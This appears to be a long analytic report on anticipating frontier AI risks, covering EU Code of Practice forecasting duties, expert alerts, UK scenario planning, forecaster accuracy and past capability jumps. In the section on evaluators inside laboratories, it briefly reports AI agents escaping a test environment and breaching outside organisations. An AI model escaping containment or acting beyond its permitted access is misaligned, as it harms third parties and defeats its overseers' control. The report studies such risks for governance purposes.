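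The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that such models could cause. Developers can sign a voluntary code to help show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's commitments on safety and security.

Signatories agree to gather information about each risk from sources other than tests of the model itself. The suggested methods, which amount to horizon scanning, include literature reviews, expert panels and forecasts of trends in algorithms, computing power, data and energy use. A developer may choose among these methods, so it could do a literature review and never convene a panel. However, it must use what it learns when designing its evaluations, so the scan directly influences what gets tested.

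The Code also calls for forecasts. For most systemic risks, a signatory defines tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and several developers can produce forecasts together, but each must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

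A forecast can trigger action even if the model has not failed a test. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. If they can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, they must act before that happens by adding safeguards, reassessing the risks and, where necessary, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. Their judgment of what is acceptable includes a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

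The main weakness is that each developer sets its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable. Each developer must review its framework at least once a year after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is becoming inadequate. The early-review clause is important because, at METR's 89-day doubling time, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about seventeenfold in a year. In a report on each model, developers also tell the AI Office which techniques they intend to use to develop it over the next six months.

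The AI Office receives an unredacted copy of each framework and every update. Over time, this will give it a series of dated forecasts from companies that know their own plans, which is better data than most outside scanners will ever have. It could then compare the forecasts with the models that followed.

Someone inside the company also has to act on a forecast. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories assign four responsibilities: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The people with these responsibilities need staff, money, information and computing power. The risk owner is the obvious person to receive a scanning team's warning.

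Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists outside evaluations and monitoring of released models among the subjects of those requests.

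### Who can raise the alarm in Europe

The AI Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel must have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU, or that it meets the legal test for systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the capabilities needed to meet that test if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. A simple majority of the panel can approve an alert, which must include the relevant facts and a justification.

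An alert allows the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model and request measures from the developer. The Commission can also classify the model as posing systemic risk, which gives the developer additional duties. If the panel needs more evidence, a third of its members can authorise a request that the Commission obtain information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse.

No alert appears to be publicly known so far, though the panel may have issued one without its becoming public, because it has to protect confidential information. The panel has also had little time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025 until the Commission's full powers began a year later. But the Commission didn't appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so there was no panel for ten of those twelve months. The experts first met in person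 on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

Alerts are also of limited use for horizon scanning because they must concern a model. If the experts notice a new training technique that could make future models dangerous, they can mention it in their general advice, but they cannot issue an alert until somebody builds such a model.

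People inside a company may know about a new capability before outsiders do. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously to the AI Office and answer its questions. Companies that build products on another developer's model have a separate channel for complaints about that developer. The public complaints tool is of little use here because it doesn't cover the obligations on general-purpose models and requires people to identify themselves.

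### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Outsiders learned of both incidents only after they happened.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, as the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*. Both commitments are voluntary.

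Evaluators based at an AI company might learn of a new technique while it is still an experiment, or see scores change during training. How useful this is to anyone else depends on whom the evaluators may tell. If they can report only to the company's management, a government gains no lead time.

The European Code, by Samwald and colleagues, has terms that an agreement could borrow. It gives outside evaluators free access to a company's most capable released model, to that model's written reasoning and to a version with the fewest safeguards. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. For evaluators who work inside a company before a model's release, a right to inform a government institute immediately would be even more useful than a right to publish.

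Access will not help if evaluators test only for dangers they already expect. *Cyber attacks?* (Blanchette and Vaast, 2026) argues that organisations should use any slowdown to build "anticipatory thinking" into tests and governance, so that they consider unlikely but serious failures beforehand. It is an opinion article and offers no evidence that such exercises work, but the July break-in is a good example of a failure that a test's designers had not prepared for.

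### Planning without probabilities

When nobody can give a probability that others will accept, the British government plans for several futures at once. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) describes five possible worlds without assessing how likely each one is.

The office built its first set of scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate, and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which made 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office treated job losses as a separate, sixth uncertainty and rewrote the evidence.

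AI progress slows in two of the new scenarios, continues in two, and accelerates in one until AI outperforms human experts at nearly all mental work. None includes new action by the British government, so officials can add a proposed policy to each one and ask how well it would work.

An invented example shows how this can lead to a decision. The figures are total costs, including the harm each policy fails to prevent. Regret is how much more a policy costs in a given future than the best policy for that future.

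| Policy | Progress slows | Progress continues | Progress takes off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 40 | 24 |
| Build testing capacity | 2 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Restrict new models now | 12 | 13 | 16 | 12 |

Building testing capacity has the smallest maximum regret, so it is a reasonable choice for a government that cannot say which future is most likely. A government that cared only about the worst outcome would restrict new models, because restriction has the lowest figure in the take-off column, 16. If the figure for testing capacity in that column were 30 instead of 20, its largest regret would rise to 14, and restriction would be the best choice by both measures. A government that leaves out probabilities therefore still has to settle the dispute about losses.

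Scenarios without probabilities can also mislead. Some readers will treat all five as equally likely, and others will plan for the one that suits them. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have used the scenarios widely to test policies, but doesn't show which decisions changed as a result.

The office lists early warning among the uses of its scenarios, and officials can combine them with indicators for this purpose. If the share of AI research done by AI rose sharply, for example, officials could turn to the plan they had already tested against the take-off scenario. The scenarios also need regular revision. The office published its 2023 set only in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later.

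## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

The weight a warning deserves depends partly on how often similar warnings have been right. Few scanning teams have checked their past warnings, and the best reviews of whole scans come from conservation and health care. In AI, researchers have mostly evaluated forecasts of particular results, such as a model's score on a test.

### Reviews from conservation and health care

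In 2009, a group of conservation scientists listed 15 little-known issues that could have large effects on biodiversity. *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019) followed each issue through scientific papers and the news. Five of them, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, appeared to have had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

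The precision of the list is therefore 33% if only widespread effects count, and 73% if moderate ones count too. With only 15 issues, the 73% is compatible with a true figure from about 45% to 92%. The reviewers were also grading their own group's work and had to decide what counted as "moderate". The review cannot give a hit rate, because it leaves out any important issues that the scientists failed to list.

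Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre warned the health service about new technologies that might have a large impact. In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004) treated the centre's predictions like medical test results and compared them with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later.

| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
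|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 71% | 36% to 92% |
| False-alarm rate | 27% | 20% to 36% |
| Precision | 14% | 6% to 30% |
| Share of unflagged technologies that did stay unimportant | 98% | 92% to 99% |

The centre caught most of the important technologies (71%), but about six out of seven of its flags were wrong. The rates imply that important technologies were rare here too, at about 6% of the total, so a flag raised the chance that a technology was important from 6% to 14%. The interval for the hit rate matches five hits out of seven, which suggests that the 71% is based on only seven important technologies.

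Simpson and colleagues considered this accuracy acceptable but pointed out two problems with measuring it. The health service uses early warnings to control how new technologies spread, so a correct warning may reduce a technology's impact and then look like a false alarm. Experts' later opinions are also an imperfect standard. In *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012) assessed how well the same centre had identified new drugs by comparing its work with databases of emerging technologies kept by its users and international collaborators. Databases are more consistent than opinions, but a drug that all these organisations overlooked would not appear in them.

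### Four AI results that surprised forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

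Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the groups gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the multiple-choice test of expert knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
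| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Participants forecast a score on each of the three benchmarks, so each percentage is presumably the chance they gave to a score at least as high as the one models reached. For a well-calibrated forecaster, meaning one whose predicted events happen about as often as the forecaster expects, these percentages should average about 50% over many questions. The specialists averaged about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%.

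If the four results had been independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would have given all of them 20.1% or less only about one time in 600. But language models improved faster than people expected after 2022, which probably raised all four results. The table is therefore good evidence that forecasters misjudged that period, and much weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI.

### Scoring a probability

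The Olympiad is an international contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Since that outcome is a plain yes or no, it can show how the Brier score works. This is the usual measure of accuracy for probabilities:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

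The superforecasters' 2.3% gives a score of (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, and the specialists' 8.6% gives (0.086 − 1)², or 0.84. Both scores are very poor, although the specialists' is slightly better. If no AI system had reached the gold standard, the superforecasters would have scored better, with 0.0005 to the specialists' 0.007.

Because the score squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 10% chance. If they say 10%, their expected score is 0.09, where lower is better. If they say 0% to sound certain, they will usually score 0, but the 10% chance of scoring 1 raises their expected score to 0.10.

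An average Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were. From December 2018 to December 2019, the forecasting website Metaculus and the AI Index, a project that tracks trends in AI, held a contest in which participants made 2,700 predictions on 100 questions about AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), the record of a workshop where a Metaculus speaker presented early results, reports an average Brier score of 0.146, although many questions had yet to resolve.

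The Metaculus community's Brier score of about 0.145 is 42% lower than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. But if only a fifth of the events had happened, answering 20% to every question would have scored 0.16, almost as good as the community. A scanning team that publishes its Brier score should therefore also publish the score of a simple rule for comparison.

### Simple rules that were hard to beat

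The institute compared the tournament's participants with two rules that need no expertise, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual superforecasters and specialists failed to beat either rule across the 38 questions.

The participants may have forecast better than that result suggests. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on such questions. The no-change rule must have done badly on an AI benchmark where scores were rising steeply. The institute's summary does not compare the participants with trend extrapolation on the AI questions alone, which is the comparison most needed by people scanning for AI capabilities.

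The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. A panel therefore has to offer something trend extrapolation cannot, such as an early warning that a trend will break or a view on a technique that has no trend yet.

Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate of these groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

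The specialists forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters did, but this may not reflect better knowledge of AI. On climate technology, where progress was slower than expected, the specialists' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'.

| Result in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Specialists' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
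| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

The specialists in each field expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' for technologies that advanced quickly and less accurate for those that advanced slowly. The comparison covers only a few questions and different groups of specialists, but a convenor who gives specialists more weight because of their record on AI may partly be rewarding optimism.

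The institute also found no significant correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Someone's accuracy in forecasting test scores is therefore little reason to trust their view of the distant future.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran an experiment that compared forecasts of AI benchmark scores with the actual results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, results on tests such as MATH were far higher than AI experts and superforecasters had thought likely. The superforecasters, recruited through the company Hypermind, were furthest off, while the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

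Forecasts in a later survey were more accurate. Respondents predicted how well AI would do on five benchmarks by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the outcomes. The medians were about right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering. They were fairly close on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair.

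The exception was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Based on explanations from a few dozen respondents, Epoch AI's writer guesses that this was partly because respondents expected the test to be hard and so did not extend the existing trend. Using the simple rule in the tournament would have prevented that mistake.

A shorter horizon probably explains part of the improvement. A forecaster who misjudges the annual rate of progress by ten points will be off by ten points after one year and about thirty after three, unless the test saturates first. Forecasters in 2025 had also watched language models improve for several years, which those in 2021 had not. The survey does not separate these explanations, and some of the improvement may also come from having different respondents.

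### A virology test years ahead of schedule

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters on when AI would reach several capabilities that might increase biological risk. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests the ability to troubleshoot experiments. The median respondent expected AI to do this after 2030.

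The researchers then checked this with SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that models had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong answers to long written questions about biological threats. Someone who relied on the panel's dates would have planned for the wrong decade, and the error was discovered only because someone ran the test.

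The study also asked how much these capabilities would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put that risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the test. Because a model had already done so, the two answers, taken literally, implied that the annual risk was already 1.5%.

After the test result became public, the institute surveyed another group for a study of laboratory skills, and that group's median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. Although the groups and the definitions of an outbreak differed slightly, the match suggests that people attach less significance to a capability once it has arrived than they had expected to. Perhaps they had imagined that a model able to pass the test could also do much more. Some may not have heard of the result.

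The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Nobody can score these estimates yet, and the event may be too rare to ever test them properly.

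### Novices in the laboratory

High scores on a written test do not show that a model can help a beginner do practical work. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial to measure uplift, the improvement people gain from using an AI system. In a laboratory, 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt a set of tasks with few instructions. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The others could also use language models from mid-2025, some of which lacked their usual biosecurity safeguards.

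Before the results came in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of each group in the study would finish all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
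|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most respondents expected the models to help considerably. In the trial, the group with models did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters made the most accurate forecasts and virologists the least accurate. Experts may underestimate how hard their work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 virologists, and Parry and colleagues caution that the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy.

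Only five people (6.6%) succeeded in the internet-only group and four (5.2%) in the other group, which was almost the same size. Four successes out of about 77 are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% for that group was clearly too high. The range for the internet-only group is about 2% to 15%, which includes the forecast of 12%, so the apparent overestimate there could be due to chance.

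Three months later, after learning the results, 65 of the respondents answered a second survey. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, a modest change that seems right for a trial with nine successes.

The respondents also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts allow for little improvement in the models, so the panel may have overcorrected for its first mistake. Nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models, which could show whether it did.

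### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

Some of LEAP's short-term forecasts can already be compared with early results. In the fourth survey, in November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

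This advance was smaller than it looks. A reader commenting on the article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best models before it had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 12% to 62% on problems of this kind. The experts' forecast of 14% for the top score was wrong, but one result on 15 problems is weak evidence of how far they misjudged the models' ability.

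In its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The highest figure when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's median forecast and was within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

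These forecasts show that extending a trend requires choosing which period's trend to extend. The experts' median forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of the year, implies doubling about every seven months, which was the pace over the previous six years. A doubling time of four months would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours, and the 89 days that METR measured for the 50% horizon would have given about 11. A careful forecaster using the longest available series would have reached the experts' median, but the recent data pointed to faster growth.

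Superforecasters are no longer consistently more cautious than experts. In the same survey, their median forecast for when a model would complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also repeated a question from the first survey about AI's effect on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The superforecasters who answered both times raised their average by 0.39 points to 7.89, and the experts raised theirs by 0.20 to 8.06. This narrowed the gap between the groups, but nobody can check either answer until 2040.

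### AI 2027 and other bold predictions

Not all forecasts have underestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario, describes how AI might progress through 2027, including a rapid advance from automated programming to systems far beyond human ability. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated how fast events had moved compared with it.

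For each quantitative prediction, they calculated a pace. An increase predicted to take six months that actually took 12 would have a pace of 50%. The overall pace was about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% in a preliminary update in July. At 65%, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

The result depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they grouped the predictions by category. Averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse guide. They were assessing their own forecasts, but they published an unflattering main figure, and other people can redo the calculation because the scenario contained numbers and dates.

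If events unfold at 65% to 75% of the pace in a scenario, its timing is wrong, but it would still have been useful to a reader who cared mainly about the order of events. The error is also on the safer side for lead time, because the reader would have prepared too early. However, the error is larger for events further in the future. If the pace stayed at 65%, the dramatic events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay those events further.

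Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months. In Todd's assessment, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, also underestimated progress. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic.

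Todd calls the error in company leaders' predictions slight and suggests reading "in six months" as "in six to 18 months". But a prediction that comes true in 18 months instead of six is off by a factor of three, a much larger proportional error than Lifland and Kokotajlo found in their own scenario. Company leaders also choose what to predict in public and have products to sell, so their statements are not a fair sample of what they believe.

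### Are test scores underestimated and practical effects overestimated?

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's performance on tests and overestimate its practical effects. This is plausible because developers can train models for the kind of problem that a test contains, while practical work also needs equipment, manual skill and people who know which question to ask. If it were true, a scanning team should forecast gains in test scores earlier and practical effects later.

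| Forecasts | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's experiment, 2021–2023 | Test scores | Higher than experts and superforecasters expected |
| Tournament, 2022 | Three test scores and an Olympiad medal | Higher or earlier than both groups expected |
| Biorisk study | Virology test | Years earlier than the median forecast |
| Survey for 2025 | Five test scores | Close on four, higher on one |
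| LEAP, 2025–2026 | A programming test and task length | One forecast passed early, one nearly reached early |
| *AI 2027* | Various quantitative measures | Slower than predicted |
| Novice trial | Practical laboratory work | Much lower than predicted |

Forecasts of AI performance on tests have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, partly because of when forecasts can be checked. Suppose experts expect a model to pass a test in 2031. If one passes in 2025, the forecast is immediately known to be too cautious, but if none passes until 2040, the forecast can't be shown to be too bold before 2031. Long-range forecasts that have already failed will therefore mostly be underestimates. The forecasts for the virology test and the Olympiad medal are examples. LEAP's forecasts are too, because a record score can only rise, so a forecast of one can be proved too low before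 its deadline but not too high.

Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed are fairer evidence because they can turn out too high or too low. Steinhardt's experiment used such forecasts, and the tournament's three benchmarks appear to have done so too. Results in both were well above expectations. In the survey for 2025, only one of five forecasts was far off. Forecasts from 2021 and 2022 therefore did tend to underestimate test scores, but there is little evidence that forecasts made one year ahead still do.

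The evidence on AI's practical effects comes from a single trial, in which forecasters overestimated the effect. If they were equally likely to guess too high or too low, one overestimate would occur half the time. The tournament's climate questions also suggest that forecasters overestimate practical effects, since hydrogen plants and carbon capture machines have to work outside a test too. In British health care, most of the technologies the scanning centre flagged had less impact than it predicted. These other fields offer only hints, because costs, regulation and investment matter differently there, and they cannot make up for the missing cases in AI.

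The trial's respondents judged how much existing models would help people, whereas the benchmark forecasters predicted how good future models would be. Perhaps people overestimate today's models and underestimate the rate of improvement. That would produce the same table even if there were no difference between tests and practical work. A team should then make a different correction, lowering its estimates of what current models can do for people but still expecting those effects to grow faster than a panel predicts.

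To tell these explanations apart, researchers could ask one panel to forecast both how a future model will score on a written test and how much it will help people with the corresponding practical task, with the same deadline for both forecasts. Even ten such pairs, in fields as different as laboratory work, programming and office administration, would be informative. If the cases were independent and forecasters were as likely to be too high as too low, they would overestimate the practical effect in at least nine of ten cases only about 1% of the time.

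## Three capability jumps and the signals that came before them

One way to judge whether a scan could give useful warnings is to look at what was visible before past capability jumps. Three recent jumps are well documented: the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, a leap in AI systems' ability to break into computer networks in 2026, and a sudden rise in scores on a puzzle benchmark the same year.

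### A test against hindsight

After a jump, someone can nearly always find an old paper that seems to have predicted it. Suppose researchers publish 200 speculative ideas in a year, and each independently has a 2% chance of leading to a major advance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, so at least one paper will probably look prophetic afterward even if every researcher was guessing.

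An earlier signal therefore counts here only if somebody recorded and dated it before the event, and if it was specific enough to be wrong, such as "a model will score above 50% on this test by December" rather than "models will get better at reasoning." Equally strong signals that no jump followed also have to count, because someone scanning at the time could not have told the difference.

Research papers rarely pass this test because most report results without making predictions. A scanner can still base a prediction on those results, so it is worth checking whether anyone did.

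A forecast's deadline can affect whether it counts as correct as much as its wording does. In spring 2023, AutoGPT, an open-source program that had GPT-4 set its own tasks in a loop, became one of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks. It tended to get stuck, and agents did not become much more useful that year. A forecast of useful self-directed agents would have counted as a false alarm with a one-year deadline but a hit with a three-year one.

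### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI measures the effect using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

| Model | Release | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
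| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by the scale |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2 to 139.3 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |

The index rose 3.8 points in the 15 months to June 2024, then 5.8 points in 12 weeks, about eight times as fast. Another edition of Epoch's index gives 4.2 and 5.9 points. The scores have wide intervals, but the jump is still slightly too large for them to explain. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, progress before o1-preview was faster than it looked, and the trend would have reached 131.7 by September, which is still below the bottom of o1-preview's interval.

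But models without this kind of training caught up quickly. One, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, matched o1-preview's score in February 2025, less than five months later. Epoch AI also dates the acceleration of its index to April 2024, before o1-preview was released, so reasoning models cannot be the only cause. They made more difference after September 2024, since when the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

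#### The papers that came first

The basic trade-off had been published three years earlier. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play the board game Hex and measured how far extra computation during play could replace training. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program needed about 15 times less computation during play to be equally strong. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, examined several techniques for making the same trade in language models as well as games. They found that a developer could often cut training computation roughly tenfold by increasing computation at the time of use by a similar or somewhat larger factor.

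A Hex program can use extra thinking time to find better moves by trying them out, because the rules determine who has won. A language model working on a proof has no such rules to check its answer against, so researchers tried to train a checker.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had one model write many solutions to each problem and trained another to pick the best. This helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (May 2023), Lightman and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to judge every step of a solution, not just the final answer. They used it to choose among many attempts and solved 78% of a sample of competition mathematics problems.

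In mid-2023, a scanner who had read all four papers could have correctly predicted that a leading developer would release a language model by the end of 2024 that spends more computation on harder questions, and that its largest gains would be in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues report that extra computation at the time of use brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

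The sentence is much easier to write now than it was then, because other evidence pointed the opposite way. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., October 2023) found that models often gave worse answers after reviewing their own reasoning without outside feedback. Other techniques looked at least as promising. In December 2023, Gu and Dao introduced Mamba, an alternative to the transformer that matched transformers twice its size and ran faster. Some later models use it as a component, but no comparable jump in the best scores followed. A scanning team with time for one deep investigation that winter could reasonably have chosen Mamba.

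#### Who saw it coming

The closest thing to a forecast is probably in *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He argued that models could sustain only a short chain of coherent thought, that fairly small improvements in training might let them think for far longer, and that this could help as much as a huge increase in training computation. He was right about the mechanism three months before o1-preview came out, but he gave no release date or benchmark score that could have proved him wrong. In July, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. Nobody appears to have published a dated forecast of how large the jump would be.

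People inside OpenAI had known much longer. Reuters reported on an earlier stage of the work, called Q*, in November 2023, so the company probably had some form of the technique at least ten months before the release. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of AI benchmarks, traces a direct line from step-by-step prompting through Q* and Strawberry to o1. That history may well be correct, but it was written after the fact and fails the hindsight test, because nobody in 2022 could have known which of many prompting tricks would lead to a new kind of model.

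So the papers gave at least 16 months' warning of the technique, and the essay and the news reports gave two or three months' warning that something was close. Others copied the model quickly after its release. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, overtook o1-preview on Epoch's index after about four months. A government that began preparing only on release day had those four months before anyone could download a model at least as good.

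### Cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a trend line, which the scanners of 2023 lacked. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, explains how it works. In each task in the institute's test suite, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

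In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. The first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. Then two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

A rough calculation indicates the size of the miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, reached 16 minutes in AISI's tests. Eight hours is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings.

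| Basis | When models would manage eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|
| November estimate, 8 months per doubling | Around the start of 2029 |
| February estimate, 4.7 months per doubling | Late summer 2027 |
| Tests of Mythos Preview | Spring 2026, when it completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt |

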